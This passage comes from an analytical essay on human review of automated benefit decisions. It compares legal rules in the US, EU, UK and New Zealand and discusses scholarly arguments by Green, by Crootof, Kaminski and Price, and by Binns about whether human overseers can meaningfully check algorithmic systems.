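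New York's legislature passed a much stronger rule in 2024. The law, as signed that December, barred state agencies from using automated decision systems to deliver public assistance without continuing human review. Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained to use it, and be able to approve, deny or change its decisions. Since an amendment in February 2025, the law has mainly required an inventory of the state's AI systems and disclosure of tools used in employment decisions. It appears to contain no general duty to review benefit decisions.

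The federal government briefly required something close to a human alternative. A 2024 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget required federal agencies to let people opt out, where practicable, of AI that affected their rights, and to give them timely human consideration if they wanted to contest its effects. The memorandum largely followed the Blueprint, but its opt-out did not cover AI used only to detect or investigate fraud, the kind of system that has produced many of the worst benefit errors.

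The Trump administration replaced this memorandum in April 2025. The new one drops the opt-out but still requires agencies to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, when they use AI for decisions with serious consequences. It also calls for agencies to test AI before using it and to train the people who oversee it. Agencies had a year to comply. Neither memorandum directly governs the states, which run unemployment insurance and most of Medicaid and food assistance.

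New Zealand's government wants to widen the use of automation in benefit decisions. The Green Party (2026), which opposes the government's Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill, says it would allow automated systems to make "any and all decisions on benefits". The party argues that a computer cannot judge what a family in hardship needs or whether the rules suit the family's situation. The ministry would not have to use this power, and software that only approved claims would do little harm. But the power would also cover refusals and judgements about hardship, so the safeguards would have to come from elsewhere in the law.

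| Rule | What it offers a benefit claimant | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No solely automated decision unless a law allows it, with human intervention on request | In force; amendment not adopted by mid-November 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Trained overseers with authority, and an explanation | Benefit duties postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Human intervention after an automated decision | Automated-decision rules in force since February 2026 |
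| New York's 2024 law | Originally, human review of benefit systems | Narrowed in February 2025 |
| US federal memoranda | Human review and appeal, where appropriate | Opt-out dropped in April 2025 |
| New Zealand bill | Automation of any benefit decision | Due for first reading on 29 May 2026 |

### Reviewers without power, reasons or time

None of the EU rules applied to the Australian or American cases, and the Dutch and Polish systems began before the GDPR. But the same failures could happen in an EU country today, so it matters which rules would cover them.

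| What the reviewer lacked | Example | Article 22 | AI Act, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to change the result | Australian aged care assessors | Applies | Requires authority, if the algorithm counts as AI |
| Reasons for the flag | Dutch childcare reviewers | Uncertain | Requires outputs that staff can interpret |
| Time to disagree | Polish job counsellors | Probably applies | No minimum time |
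| Freedom to reject a faulty rule | Michigan's fraud investigators | Uncertain | Probably does not apply |

The assessors are the clearest case. If nobody can alter the funding level, the software decides it, however carefully a person collects the answers. A government could still authorise this by law, but it would have to let claimants obtain intervention from someone who, unlike the assessor, could change the funding level. That safeguard would not help an older person who never complained.

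Dutch reviewers could approve a flagged application, so a court might find that they made a real decision even though they did not know why the model had flagged it. The *SCHUFA* ruling would help parents only if the reviewers' decisions drew strongly on the score. The AI Act offers parents more, because a risk score with no indication of what raised it would be hard to reconcile with the Act's duty to let staff interpret the output.

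Polish counsellors had the formal power to choose another profile but almost never used it. Under the guidance that token gestures don't count as human review, these profiles look like automated decisions. The AI Act's duty to support overseers might be read to include giving them enough time, but an office could claim that a training course is enough. The act would not apply if the profiling formula counted as a set of rules written by people.

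Michigan's investigators had to apply the averaging rule, which constrained them more than a lack of time did. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns who or what makes the decision, so replacing the software with an official who must follow the same rule may satisfy it without correcting anything. Other legal requirements cover more than who decides. The GDPR separately requires personal data to be accurate, and Australian courts ended Robodebt because the government had no lawful basis for the debts.

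### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that better definitions of human review cannot fix these gaps. His survey covers 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and texts about American risk assessment tools. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for meaningful oversight.

People cannot do what human review policies expect of them. They follow the software's wrong advice, override its good advice, and give more weight to whatever it measures. Explanations can increase their trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong. In London, police officers judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Green notes that under a right to human intervention, people who have already been harmed must find out about the right and use it themselves.

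This evidence is strongest for predictions, where a reviewer often has little to go on except the data behind the score, and weaker for benefit decisions that a document can settle. Australian officers who had payslips corrected false debts, and Allegheny's screeners, whom Green acknowledges as an exception, often noticed scores that were wrong because records were missing. Green's broad conclusion that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms therefore applies much better to reviews of fraud risk scores than to reviews of disputed wage records.

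Second, requiring oversight makes faulty systems look safe. Green's example closest to benefits is the Austrian employment service's algorithm for deciding what help jobseekers should get. The service promoted the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm only a "second opinion" that staff would review. An agency can take credit when the software works and blame the reviewing official when it fails, even though the official did not choose or design it.

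In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only if it influences them. The court relied on judges' discretion to answer doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness that it could have investigated directly.

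These examples show that officials use human review to defend doubtful systems, as the DWP did when it concluded it had no immediate concerns about discrimination. It is harder to show that they would have abandoned the systems without that defence, since Robodebt's managers removed the manual check and went ahead anyway. Green's second claim convincingly describes how officials justify systems, but it is less certain that it explains why they adopt them.

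### Proof before use, and public approval

Green proposes a two-stage process he calls institutional oversight. He does not want governments to ban algorithms altogether, or to give up human oversight and trust the software. In the first stage, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in the decision. It should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, does not suit the decision or is untrustworthy, even with a person in charge. It would also need evidence that the algorithm improves officials' decisions and that the planned oversight works. In the second stage, the agency would publish this justification, and could not use the system until the public had reviewed and approved it through a democratic process.

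The important change in Green's proposal is that agencies would bear the burden of proof. At present, a claimant or watchdog usually has to show that review failed. Under the proposal, Australia's health department could not have taken away assessors' power to override its tool based on trial data that its own consultants thought insufficient to justify replacing the assessors. Nevada would have had to test whether referees catch its tool's wrong drafts, as well as how often the drafts are right.

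An approval process would depend heavily on what it accepts as evidence. Robodebt's officials could have presented their pilot as proof of success, although it could not show that the debts were real. The process therefore needs independent experts who can reject the agency's measure of success. The Royal Commission later recommended something close to this.

Public approval is a weaker test than evidence. A legislature may approve a harsh system aimed at unpopular claimants, and it can easily miss a technical fault, as Australia's did with the jobseeker software. Approval also happens once, but rules, data and workloads change, so an agency would have to repeat its tests. If the existing paper process wrongly ends people's coverage, as Tennessee's did, a demanding standard that delays new software could keep a worse system in place. It would be fairer to hold the old process to the same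 standard.

### Designing the reviewer's job

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price offer a different remedy, which is to decide what the person is for. They agree that adding a person to an automated process does not necessarily combine the strengths of both, and can combine the weaknesses. But they think policymakers often fail because they never define the person's role. The reviewer's job differs depending on whether they are meant to correct errors, keep the process running when the software breaks down, give reasons, treat people with dignity, take responsibility or deliberately slow things down.

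An official whose job is to correct errors needs original documents, time and the power to change the result. One who helps claimants deal with the system needs a phone line and a good knowledge of how the system works, but may not need to recheck the calculation. In Colorado, ID.me's referee did this job well once Bill Baine could get through. An official whose main function is to take the blame protects the agency, and fear of blame may make her less willing to disagree with the software.

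This answers part of Green's first claim, because people failing at a badly designed job does not show that they would fail at a well-designed one. Crootof, Kaminski and Price look to industries such as railways and nuclear power, where regulators have long set rules for the combined system of people and machines. These industries train operators for specific tasks and investigate accidents. A benefits agency could do the same, but its failures are much less visible than a train crash, and the person harmed may never report them. Even a well-designed job would still need the kind of evidence that Green demands.

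### Judgement of the individual case

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, Reuben Binns, a researcher at Oxford, defends human judgement on grounds of individual justice, which means deciding each case on its own facts instead of applying a generalisation that may not fit. An algorithm can take account of many facts, but only those its designers or its data have already made relevant, so someone has to notice when an unanticipated fact should matter. Even if software made fewer mistakes on average, a person could therefore have a fair complaint if nobody had considered what was different about her.

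Binns recognises that individual justice can conflict with other kinds of justice, such as treating similar people consistently. An official who listens to one claimant's circumstances may miss the same circumstances in someone less articulate. Officials also use their own generalisations and stereotypes. His argument is a reason to have a person decide where the law calls for judgement, but it does not guarantee that the person will judge well.

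Green cites Binns and accepts that officials need discretion when rules cannot cover every situation. He doubts that they can keep that discretion once they see a score, because the score draws their attention to the factors it measures. He would improve or stop using an algorithm that leaves out something essential, but Binns's argument suggests that some essential facts cannot be listed in advance.

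Individual justice adds little when the law sets an income limit and the only dispute is what a claimant earned last month. She needs someone to check her payslip. Individual justice matters much more when the law leaves a choice to an official, such as whether to cancel an Australian jobseeker's payment, because neither a payslip nor an accuracy score can settle that choice.
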